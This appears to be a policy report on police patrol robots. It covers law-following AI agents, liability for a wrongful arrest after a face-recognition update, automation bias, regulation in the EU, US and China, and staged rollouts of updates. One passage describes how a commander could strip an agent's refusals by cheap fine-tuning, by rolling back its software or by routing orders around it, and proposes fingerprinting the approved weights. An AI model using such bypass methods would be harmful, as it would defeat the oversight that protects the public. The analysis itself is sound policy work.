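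Earlier scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can now read laws in ordinary language. A future agent could look up the relevant law, apply it to the case and consult a lawyer when the answer was unclear. The law would impose duties directly on the agent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical review, describes the central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

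*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments in particular should verify, before handing any power to AI agents, that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. This is because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards.

It would make little sense to build this into a T2's vision model, which only labels objects in camera images. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with future agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. In a patrol fleet, such an agent could sit in the control platform, with access to the orders for all the robots. This matters because a commander could divide an unlawful operation into harmless-looking pieces. Each robot would be told only to stand at a certain gate, but the agent could detect from the combined orders that the robots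 were surrounding a parliament.

The agent would also have to know the facts. An order to keep everyone out of a building is lawful if there is a gas leak and unlawful if the aim is to prevent a vote. The cameras may show the same street in both cases, and the commander could claim there was a leak. A human officer might hear the truth from the radio, a relative or the people at the gate. An agent would need sources of information that the commander doesn't control, but these would also give outsiders a way to deceive it.

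### Who defines the law, and who can alter the model?

A ruler who controls the legislature can make repression legal. In Beijing, the government had declared martial law before the troops moved in, so an agent that followed current law might have had no legal grounds to refuse its orders. The proposal works better where a constitution limits what the government can order. In Seoul, the martial law decree banned the activities of the National Assembly, but the constitution gave the assembly the right to end martial law. An agent would have let the lawmakers into the building if it put the constitution first, but would have helped to close it if it followed the newest decree.

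O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise core constitutional and criminal law, which favours the second agent. But somebody would still have to decide in advance which laws count as core, and whose interpretation the agent should accept overnight, when the courts are closed. If the agent accepts the interpretation of the government's own lawyers, it offers little protection against the government. Even a follow-up report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describes the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

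Human officers disagree, so some usually refuse a doubtful order while the rest obey. Robots running copies of one model will tend to make the same decision. This is an advantage if the model correctly recognises an unlawful order, because all the robots refuse at once, which human forces have rarely done. If the model misreads the law, the robots might all refuse to help with a lawful evacuation, or all take part in a crime.

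The most serious objection is that whoever controls the weights can remove the refusal. Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could do this cheaply to a 2023 model. A commander might get the same effect without retraining, by restoring an older version of the software or sending the robots orders through a route that bypasses the agent.

The proposal still has some use. Altering a model takes time and technical staff, any of whom can refuse or warn someone, and it may leave evidence. If an independent body, such as a court, kept fingerprints of the approved weights and could check every robot against them, it could discover the change. It would have to do so before the robots acted, and also confirm that orders still passed through the approved model. If the police commander appoints the people who run these checks, the checks offer only as much protection as the commander allows.

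## Who answers when a patrol robot does wrong?

Courts can't punish a patrol robot or make it pay damages, so anyone it harms has to find a person or organisation to hold responsible. No court appears to have ruled yet on an arrest that began with a patrol robot's report. The closest cases are wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches and one killing with a bomb-disposal robot.

### One update, one detention

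Suppose eight American cities use the same make of patrol robot to check faces against a list of wanted people. The manufacturer buys its face-recognition model from another company. One Monday, the manufacturer updates every robot with a new version of that model. The old version wrongly matched one innocent person in 10,000, and the new one wrongly matches one in 1,000.

In each city, 100,000 people pass the robots every day. Ten of them are wanted, and the robots recognise nine of those ten.

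| Reports in one city per day | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people | 9 | 9 |
| Innocent people | 10 | 100 |
| Share of reported people who are wanted | 47% | 8% |

On Wednesday, a robot reports Maria, who is walking to work. A control room staff member approves the match. A police officer handcuffs her and holds her for six hours, until her fingerprints show that she is the wrong person.

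| Defendant | What Maria would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The officer arrested her without good enough grounds, and earlier rulings had made this clearly unlawful | Qualified immunity |
| Police force | Usually the same as for the city | In many states it is legally part of the city |
| City | The city's own policy, custom or lack of training caused the arrest | The city didn't write the update |
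| Manufacturer | The update was defective or the company was careless, and this harmed her | She has no physical injury, and an officer chose to arrest her |
| Model supplier | The model itself was defective or the supplier was careless | The manufacturer decided how to use the model |

### The officer and the city

Maria can sue the officer under Section 1983, a US federal law that lets people claim damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures. To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. An arrest requires stronger grounds, called probable cause. Six hours in custody would almost certainly count as an arrest.

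An arrest based on a reasonable mistake can be lawful, so it isn't enough for Maria to show that the officer arrested the wrong person. The officer would say that nobody had announced a change in the robots' accuracy. Maria would reply that even the old model's reports were wrong more than half the time, and that she had her driving licence in her bag.

Even if the judge agrees with Maria, the officer may have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Isaacs and colleagues explain that, in practice, a claimant needs an earlier ruling on nearly identical facts. One court ruled that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but judges in a later case held that this ruling did not clearly protect a man who was sitting with his arms raised. With patrol robots, the officer's lawyers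 could point to each new sensor or model as another difference from earlier cases.

If Maria won, the officer would probably not pay. Joanna Schwartz's study *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money people recovered in civil rights cases against the police forces it covered.

Cities have no qualified immunity, but they aren't automatically liable for what their officers do. Since the Supreme Court decided *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), claimants have had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A written instruction to arrest everyone a robot matches would probably count as such a policy. Poor training can also qualify, but only if the city showed "deliberate indifference", meaning it knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Courts usually expect a pattern of similar violations as evidence.

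Two days after the update, Maria's city may have no such pattern. Other cities may already have complained, but a court might not count arrests by other police forces. Maria's lawyers would do better to look for a decision the city itself made, such as letting officers act on a match alone. State law may also allow a simpler claim for false arrest, although states differ in how far they protect cities and officers.

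### The manufacturer and the model supplier

Isaacs and colleagues expect more claims against manufacturers because qualified immunity makes it hard to sue the police. They suggest dividing responsibility according to how the harm happened.

| What happened | Example | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Police used a working robot to do harm | An operator maliciously orders the robot to use force | Police, and perhaps the manufacturer if it left out a reasonable safeguard |
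| The robot malfunctioned during a proper task | A robot on patrol hits a bystander | Manufacturer, and perhaps the police if a malfunction there was especially dangerous |
| The robot completed its task in an unexpected and harmful way | A robot catches a robber but injures bystanders | Perhaps both |

They cite the Times Square subway station as an especially dangerous place, because its platforms are narrow, its tracks are deep and the Knightscope robot there weighed nearly 400 pounds.

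Maria's case combines a malfunction with poor supervision, so under this approach both the manufacturer and the police might have to pay. Isaacs and colleagues also argue that police should perhaps face more liability as their robots become more autonomous, whereas with self-driving cars, more autonomy usually shifts liability from the driver to the manufacturer. Self-driving cars can be better than people at judging where objects are, but there is no evidence that robots are better than officers at judging whether a person is dangerous or lying.

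Maria may find it fairly easy to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If its engineers had tested both models on the faces of the same 100,000 innocent people, they would have seen about 10 false matches from the old model and 100 from the new one. She would find it harder to show the right kind of harm, because American product liability law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, whereas she lost six hours of freedom and a day's pay. The manufacturer would also blame the officer, and Maria would answer that the robot reports wanted people so that officers will arrest them.

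The supplier's liability depends on what it promised. If the model performed as its documentation described and the manufacturer set the matching threshold too low, the supplier probably did nothing wrong. Each has a reason to blame the other, and Maria may need both companies' internal test results.

To avoid these problems, Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund modelled on the American programme for people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers and police forces would pay into it, in amounts that could depend on a robot's safeguards and the number of past claims. The fund would cover violations of constitutional rights as well as injuries, and qualified immunity would not apply. This arrangement would suit Maria well, although she might never learn who was to blame.

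### Applying officers' rules to robots

Lawmakers could hold police to the same rules whether they use a robot or send an officer. Isaacs and colleagues think this would work for many rules that restrict the police. An arbitrary stop harms a person just as much if a robot makes it, so a stop by a robot should still require reasonable suspicion. Rules that give police extra powers need more care. For example, an officer who has reason to think a suspect is armed may pat them down for weapons during a stop. That power exists to protect officers, which is a poor reason to give it to a robot.

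Reasonable suspicion is harder to assess when it comes from a machine. A lawyer can ask an officer in court what looked wrong and then challenge the answer, but the officer who arrested Maria can say only that the robot reported a match. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (Joh, 2019) argues that automation undermines the idea that judges should defer to the specialised skill of the police. If the suspicion came from a model, a judge would need to know how often reports from the version in use are right. A judge who saw only last week's figure of 47% would greatly overestimate the strength of the case for arresting Maria.

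Some claims also depend on what an official knew or intended. To win a constitutional claim of racial discrimination, a claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose. Suppose the new model wrongly matched Black women ten times as often as white men. Maria would have to show that someone chose or kept the model because of that difference, not just that they knew about it. An officer who puts a false statement in a warrant application is at fault only if they lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, so an officer who repeats a robot's mistake in good faith is not at fault.

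Claims about unreasonable arrests and excessive force avoid this problem, because courts judge them by the facts the officer had and ignore the motive.

### Force when no officer is in danger

In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, a gunman who had shot dead five officers and wounded several others. After a long standoff, they attached a pound of plastic explosive to the robot and drove it towards him by remote control. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, describes this as the first time American police had deliberately used a robot to kill.

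The robot made no decisions, so it was clear who was responsible. The police chief had chosen the plan and officers carried it out. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

American courts judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and make allowances for frightened people who must decide in seconds, but a robot's operator may be a mile away and safe. Police may also use deadly force to protect others, which was the stronger justification in Dallas, but this too depends on how immediate the danger is. Joh asks whether a police robot could shoot back at someone who shoots at it. If the law treats the robot as property, the robot should not shoot back, because the law values life above property.

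Controlling a robot from a distance could make police less violent, since an operator who isn't in danger can wait for a negotiator or choose a weaker weapon. It could also make them more violent if the person on the screen no longer seems quite real. There are too few cases to show which effect is stronger.

Isaacs and colleagues would ban police weapons that can kill without a human decision. They also see a strong case for never arming police robots. If a city does arm its robots, they want stricter rules than those for officers. Under these rules, operators must first try to calm the situation, and a supervisor must unlock the weapon. Lawmakers might allow robots to use force only where it replaces something more lethal. Independent reviewers would examine every case in public. A rule that allowed only "less lethal" weapons would not rule out deaths. Joh reports that at least 48 people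 died in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors briefly chose a more permissive rule, voting 8–3 in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). The board reversed the decision a week later, after a public backlash. According to The Robot Report, the second vote was unanimous, but the resulting ban was only temporary.

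The law has changed little since then. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writes that no laws protect Americans from police who deploy armed drones and robots. This is too sweeping for drones, because Isaacs and colleagues found a federal ban on arming them and rules in seven states, but it is closer to the truth for ground robots.

State lawmakers have tried to regulate police robots. California's legislature passed a bill on armed robots in 2024, but the governor vetoed it as too restrictive for police. In May 2026, the Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 155–1 to ban armed robots and the use of robots to threaten or physically restrain people. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* (2026) describes exceptions that would let police use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies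 that pose an imminent threat. Police would need a warrant wherever the constitution requires one, and people harmed by violations could sue. The bill was waiting for the Senate in June, and it is unclear whether it has become law.

New York police policy already forbids arming robots. A proposed city law would make that ban permanent, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

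Elsewhere, the main restraint may be a manufacturer's promise. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other companies pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots. But a company can change its position. Homeland Security Newswire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* reports that the head of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, has said the company was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones.

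### Claims in Europe and China

If Maria lived in the European Union, she might not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and Greece had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The robot dogs that Athens bought in the summer fall under the older 1985 rules. A later update might bring them under the new rules if it changed the robots so much that the law treated them as new products.

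The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including updates. A manufacturer that can still send updates still has control. The defence therefore doesn't cover a defect in Monday's update, even if the city bought its robots a year earlier.

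The same applies if the fault is a missing safety update that the manufacturer could have supplied. But the manufacturer may not be liable if a city fails to install an update it received. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. A robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection may also be defective.

Under the directive, courts must also take into account how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, even if the product learned it on its own. If a city retrained its robots without the manufacturer's consent and made them substantially more dangerous, the city might count as the manufacturer. This is uncertain for a police force, because the rule applies to products supplied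 or first used in a commercial activity.

In most countries, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence wouldn't help against Maria, since an ordinary comparison of the two models would have revealed the problem.

Maria would still have to prove the defect, her harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, Maria need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

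However, the directive compensates only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Detention, privacy violations and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Maria could claim for a medically recognised anxiety disorder caused by the arrest, and for income she lost because of the disorder, but not if she was only frightened and late for work. The directive would therefore help a toddler whose foot a robot ran over much more than it would help most people whom a robot wrongly reported.

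Maria would have to bring any claim over the detention itself against the state. The European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to compensation for unlawful detention, and European data protection law allows claims if police processed her data unlawfully.

China has more patrol robots than Europe, and its law also directs a person in Maria's position to the authorities. Under the State Compensation Law, an authority that unlawfully detains someone pays them the national average daily wage for each day of detention. It can recover some of the money from an official who acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

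### The person who checks the report

Popa notes that Chinese law gives powers of coercion to officers, not equipment, so a person has to decide what happens after a T2 reports someone. Maria's city also had a person checking matches. Human review protects innocent people only if the reviewer is able and willing to overrule the robot.

People tend to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch the instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments showed it was wrong.

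Comparing faces is difficult even for people who do it at work. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, had people check lists of possible matches produced by a system for detecting passport fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

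Similar mistakes have led to arrests. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after face-recognition software suggested him as a suspect and the victim picked his photograph from a set. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. The victim's choice did little to confirm the match, because the software selects people who look like the culprit, and a witness can also mistake a lookalike for the culprit.

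Reviewing an alert helps only if the result reaches the people who act on it. In October 2025, software that scanned a Maryland school's cameras for weapons wrongly flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun. Security staff checked the alert and cancelled it, but the principal missed the cancellation and asked for help. Armed police arrived and handcuffed the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen.

The update in Maria's case also leaves less time to check each report. One reviewer working an eight-hour day had about 25 minutes for each of the old model's 19 daily reports, but has only about four minutes for each of the new model's 109. If the reviewer rejected 90% of false matches, one innocent person a day would have got through review with the old model, and ten would with the new one. If haste reduced the rejection rate to 60%, 40 would get through.

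Joh warns that a human check may mean little if the reviewer can't understand how the machine reached its conclusion. This is less of a problem for a face match, where the reviewer can compare the two photographs without understanding the model, than for a vague category such as "suspicious behaviour".

Police can also require evidence that doesn't come from the software. Detroit agreed to such a rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers wrongly arrested in 2020. Police there may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition match, or put them in a photo line-up without other evidence linking them to the crime.

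A police force could test whether its reviewers are checking matches by secretly adding known false ones to their work. If the reviewers approved eight out of 20 false matches, the force would have good reason to give them more time or training. Maria's lawyers would also want to see that result, because a city that knew its reviewers missed so many mistakes but did nothing about it would find it harder to deny deliberate indifference.

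### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think there may be cases where nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine keeps learning, its maker and user may be unable to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame either of them.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would make its own choices, and the commander didn't choose the victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

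Maria's case has no such gap. The engineers could have tested the update, the reviewer could have compared the faces and the officer could have looked at her licence. Maria's difficulty is that several people each made a small mistake. The argument applies better to robots that learn every night and change in ways nobody has tested, though even then whoever sent them out untested chose to take that risk.

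The usual reply is that the law can assign duties before anything goes wrong. Owners of dangerous animals often have to pay for injuries they didn't foresee, and the EU directive treats makers of learning machines in much the same way. A city could also name the person who must approve each update.

Matthias and Sparrow could respond that this settles who pays but doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. That objection matters little when the remedy is money for a lost day. It would matter more if a robot killed someone, because a court should not imprison someone just because their name was on a form.

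Assigning duties in advance can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer with four minutes per match is in this position. Holding the reviewer responsible would be fair only if they had enough time, information and authority to reject a match.

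### One wrong or thousands?

If the manufacturer takes until the end of Friday to withdraw the update, the robots in the eight cities will have reported innocent people 4,000 times in five days, compared with about 400 times under the old model. Some people may be reported more than once, because robots with the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

It makes sense to treat the defect as one case because the same file caused the extra reports everywhere, so there is little reason for dozens of courts to examine it separately. A single case also makes small claims practical. If 1,000 people lost $500 on average, hardly any of them would hire a lawyer alone, but together they would have a claim worth $500,000.

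American courts allow such class actions only if the claims share a question that one answer can settle. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a discrimination case on behalf of about 1.5 million women, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions separately. A shared update is much easier to treat as a common cause. But the officers also made separate decisions. One may have apologised after two minutes while another broke someone's arm, so the claims against them would probably remain separate.

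Under the EU directive's introductory text, a court should also be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. However, this passage is about products that people expect to be especially safe, and its example is life-sustaining medical devices, so a court might not apply it to patrol robots.

The number of errors can also change how courts judge each arrest. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a computer database wrongly listed a warrant for him. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence from that arrest because the error was an isolated act of negligence. It added that police might be reckless to rely on a system with widespread errors.

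An officer who trusted the robot on Monday morning may therefore have a better defence than one who trusted it on Friday, but only if the Friday officer had heard about the earlier mistakes. If the first cities complained only to the manufacturer, police elsewhere could keep arresting innocent people in good faith. The manufacturer would then have to explain why it had left the update in place.

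## What rules could govern a fleet and its updates?

In Maria's case, one update reached eight cities on the same Monday, and only wrongful arrests revealed the fault. Lawmakers could require a check before a city buys robots, before they start work and before each update. They could also decide who monitors the fleet and who may take it off the streets. Existing rules cover some of these steps, but few mention patrol robots. The strictest, in the European Union, mostly take effect in December 2027 or later.

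### Buying the robots

In much of the United States, a police force can buy a patrol robot without a vote by elected officials. Isaacs and colleagues report that New York's police acquired a Knightscope robot and Boston Dynamics robot dogs with money from seized assets, so the city council never had to approve the spending.

More than 20 American cities and counties have ordinances that restrict police purchases of surveillance technology. Oakland's 2018 ordinance requires the council to approve a surveillance technology before the police acquire it, and again before they use it for a new purpose or in a new place. New York's 2020 law is weaker because police only have to publish a policy and invite comments. San Francisco voters loosened their city's rules in 2024, and police there can now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it. A robot pilot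 as short as the one in Dublin, Ohio, which lasted less than a year, could therefore end before a policy was due.

California also has a statewide law, AB 481, on what it calls military equipment, which includes unmanned, remotely piloted ground vehicles, even unarmed ones. Before police acquire one, their city council or other governing body must approve a public policy on its purpose, capabilities and cost. Police then report every year on its use and any complaints they received, and the governing body votes on whether to renew its approval. San Francisco's 2022 votes on robots that kill were on a policy of this kind.

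AB 481 leaves two gaps for patrol robots. It may not cover a robot that drives itself, which is arguably not "remotely piloted". And if an update doubled a robot's false alarms, the council might not learn of it until the next annual report, because the update would not have changed the robot's approved purpose.

Isaacs and colleagues recommend that lawmakers authorise only narrowly defined robots, so that police must seek approval again when the technology changes. If a council approved a robot that detects missing helmets, an update that added face recognition would need a new vote. An update that only made helmet detection less accurate would not need one unless the approval also set a maximum error rate.

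### Approval in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed police uses include remote biometric identification, judging the reliability of evidence and profiling people during investigations.

A helmet detector doesn't clearly do any of these things, so the high-risk rules might not apply to it. They would apply if regulators treated it as a safety component in the management of road traffic, which is also on the list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes exemptions for systems with a listed use that pose no significant risk and perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare a human assessment. A system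 that profiles people can't use these exemptions.

If a robot's software is high-risk, its maker must manage risks throughout the system's life and allow for human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the maker must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. SUPCON's figure of "over 95%" would not be enough without an account of how it was measured. The article sets no minimum accuracy, though. Makers of most listed systems assess their own products, and outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems.

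The rules on live face recognition are stricter and have applied since February 2025. Police may use it in public places only to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must first permit it, and a country may set stricter rules. A court or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

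Police may use live face recognition only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and only within limits of time and place. A robot that compared every passer-by with a general list of wanted people, all day and all over the city, would be very hard to fit within these rules.

Physical safety falls under separate rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, but excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". It would probably not cover a robot like the T2, built for traffic police, but would probably cover a robot dog that the maker also sells to factories, even if the police in Athens owned it. A robot designed for police work could therefore face fewer safety rules than one designed for general use. The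 AI Act's exemption, as it appears in a database run by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and does not name the police.

Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped confusingly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reduces the overlap by moving the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. A robot that the Machinery Regulation doesn't cover won't be subject to those requirements either, so it will probably be classed as high-risk only if it falls under the list in Annex III of the AI Act. The same amendments postponed the main deadlines.

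| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Limits on live face recognition by police |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, except for machines built specially for police |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

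The last date matters because of an exemption for existing models. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a listed high-risk robot in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For police robots, this exemption ends in August 2030. Until then, a maker has a reason to avoid major updates, even ones that would make the robot safer.

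### What Chinese law covers

China appears to have no public national rule written specifically for police patrol robots. In 2026, it issued a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes the system as setting priorities for standards in six areas, without requiring regular reports on where robots are in use. It is mainly a plan for writing standards, so robots can't be tested against it.

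General laws cover some of what the T2 does. The Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where they are needed for public security, and requires conspicuous signs. The Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, restricts fines that rely on automated monitoring. The equipment must pass a legal and technical review, the authority must publish where the equipment is, and officers must check the equipment's records before using them as evidence.

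Hangzhou's early warning centre could satisfy the last requirement. Publishing the location is harder for a robot that can decide where to stand. These rules also concern penalties, so they may not apply to most of the T2's work. A mistaken spoken warning leads to no fine, so there is no case in which anyone has to show that the equipment passed its review.

### When does an update need new approval?

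Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that EU guidance on product rules does not require makers to repeat tests of parts the change does not affect.

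Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system that keeps learning can change its algorithm and performance without a new assessment if the maker determined those changes in advance and included them in the original assessment.

CERRE works through several examples from software that ranks job applicants. Similar changes to a high-risk patrol robot might have these results:

| Change | New assessment? |
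|---|---|
| The maker retrains the helmet detector on similar images and stays within limits it declared in advance | Probably not |
| A city uses the settings menu to lower the certainty needed for a warning | Unclear, because the weights are the same but more innocent riders get warnings |
| The maker replaces the language model with a newer one | Depends on whether the original assessment covered such a change |
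| The maker adds face recognition | Almost certainly |

Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. A city that retrained its robots on local images could therefore become responsible for the assessment that the maker normally does, and few police forces have the staff for that.

An update to one system can also cause problems in another that hasn't changed. In CERRE's example, a hospital's risk-scoring software gets an approved update that makes it more accurate. A separate alarm system that uses the scores then performs worse, because it was tuned to the old scores. A police control room that sorted robots' reports by certainty could have the same problem. Each product would have a valid approval, but nobody would have assessed them together.

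The more broadly a maker writes the original assessment, the more it can change later. A plan "to retrain the model to improve accuracy" would cover almost anything. A useful plan needs numerical limits, but regulators have not yet said how strict those limits must be.

The European Union's machinery rules use a narrower test that covers only physical safety. A modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and requires new guards, protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. An update that made a robot accuse twice as many innocent people would therefore not be a substantial modification under this test.

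### Recalls, vehicle updates and medical devices

American vehicle law relies mainly on correcting defects after sale. Makers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. Once a maker determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and must then provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also order a recall. A slow robot that moves along pavements is probably neither a motor vehicle nor a consumer product, so neither of the two main American recall systems clearly covers it.

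A recall law for police robots would need a regulator with authority over them and a broader definition of a defect. The law for cars concerns crashes, fires and injuries, but the fault that led to Maria's arrest hurt nobody physically. The new law would have to count a high rate of false accusations as a defect in itself.

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) governs vehicle software updates before they are released. It took effect in 2021, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. A maker needs a certified system for managing updates. The system must identify the software on each vehicle, check whether an update affects any feature that regulators approved, and record which vehicles received it. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The United States doesn't apply R156, but China has had a similar compulsory standard for new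 car models since January 2026.

Most of this would transfer easily to a patrol fleet. The records would have to include fingerprints of the weights and each city's settings, since a change to either can affect who gets a warning. But R156 mainly covers how carefully a maker handles updates. A well-managed update can still contain a model that mistakes pale helmets for bare heads, so police robots would also need tests of how the new version treats people.

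The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance, under a power Congress granted in 2022. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time, provided the device keeps its intended use.

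A plan for a helmet detector could allow retraining on new street images if the false-alarm rate stayed below 2% in every city and for every common helmet colour. Adding a new offence, a face list or a new physical movement would need separate approval. The tester would have to compare each version with the one that regulators first approved. If the plan instead let each version be half a percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 7% without breaking the rule.

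Such a plan works only if testers can establish the right answer. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a further test, and people can usually agree on whether a rider wore a helmet. Testers have no comparable check for "suspicious behaviour", so no regulator could set a meaningful limit on the error rate.

### Releasing an update in stages

Tests before release miss some faults, so software companies often give an update to a few machines first. How much this reveals depends on how often the fault does harm. Suppose a defect causes one harm per 10,000 robot-hours, at random. The chance of seeing at least one harm in *T* hours is

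$$1 - e^{-T/10{,}000}$$

This reaches 95% when *T* is 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000 hours. Fifty robots working ten hours a day need 60 days to reach that total, and five robots need 600 days. For other defects, the times are as follows:

| Hours per harm | Hours needed for a 95% chance | 5 robots | 50 robots | 200 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 6 days | Under a day | Under a day |
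| 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 6 days | 1.5 days |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 days | 60 days | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years | 600 days | 150 days |

A small first stage is therefore good at catching frequent faults. If a defect caused harm once every 100 hours, five robots would probably reveal it within six days, after about three harmful incidents. Updating all 200 robots at once would cause about 20 incidents on the first day.

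A small trial provides little evidence about rare faults, and even a large one can't rule out many harms across a whole fleet. Suppose 50 robots run a new version for 10 hours a day over 60 days and nobody is hurt. The maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one harm per 10,000 robot-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 200 working the same hours would still harm someone about 73 times a year.

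Detecting that an update has made an existing problem worse takes even longer. Suppose the old version caused one harm per 10,000 hours and the new one doubles the rate. In 30,000 hours, the maker should expect six harms instead of three. But the old version would also cause six or more by chance about 8% of the time. If the maker wants at most a 5% chance of blaming a harmless update, it has to wait for a seventh harm, and it would then detect the doubling only 39% of the time. To detect it 95% of the time, it would need about 170,000 hours, or 11 months with 50 robots.

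These figures assume that someone reports every harm. If only one person in five complained about a wrongful stop, the 60 days would become 300. They also assume that the trial includes the conditions that trigger the fault. A 60-day summer trial in one city can't show how the model handles snow or another city's helmets. Five robots are also too few to overload the remote operators or set off the chain reactions that appear among many robots.

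### What simulation and shared reports could add

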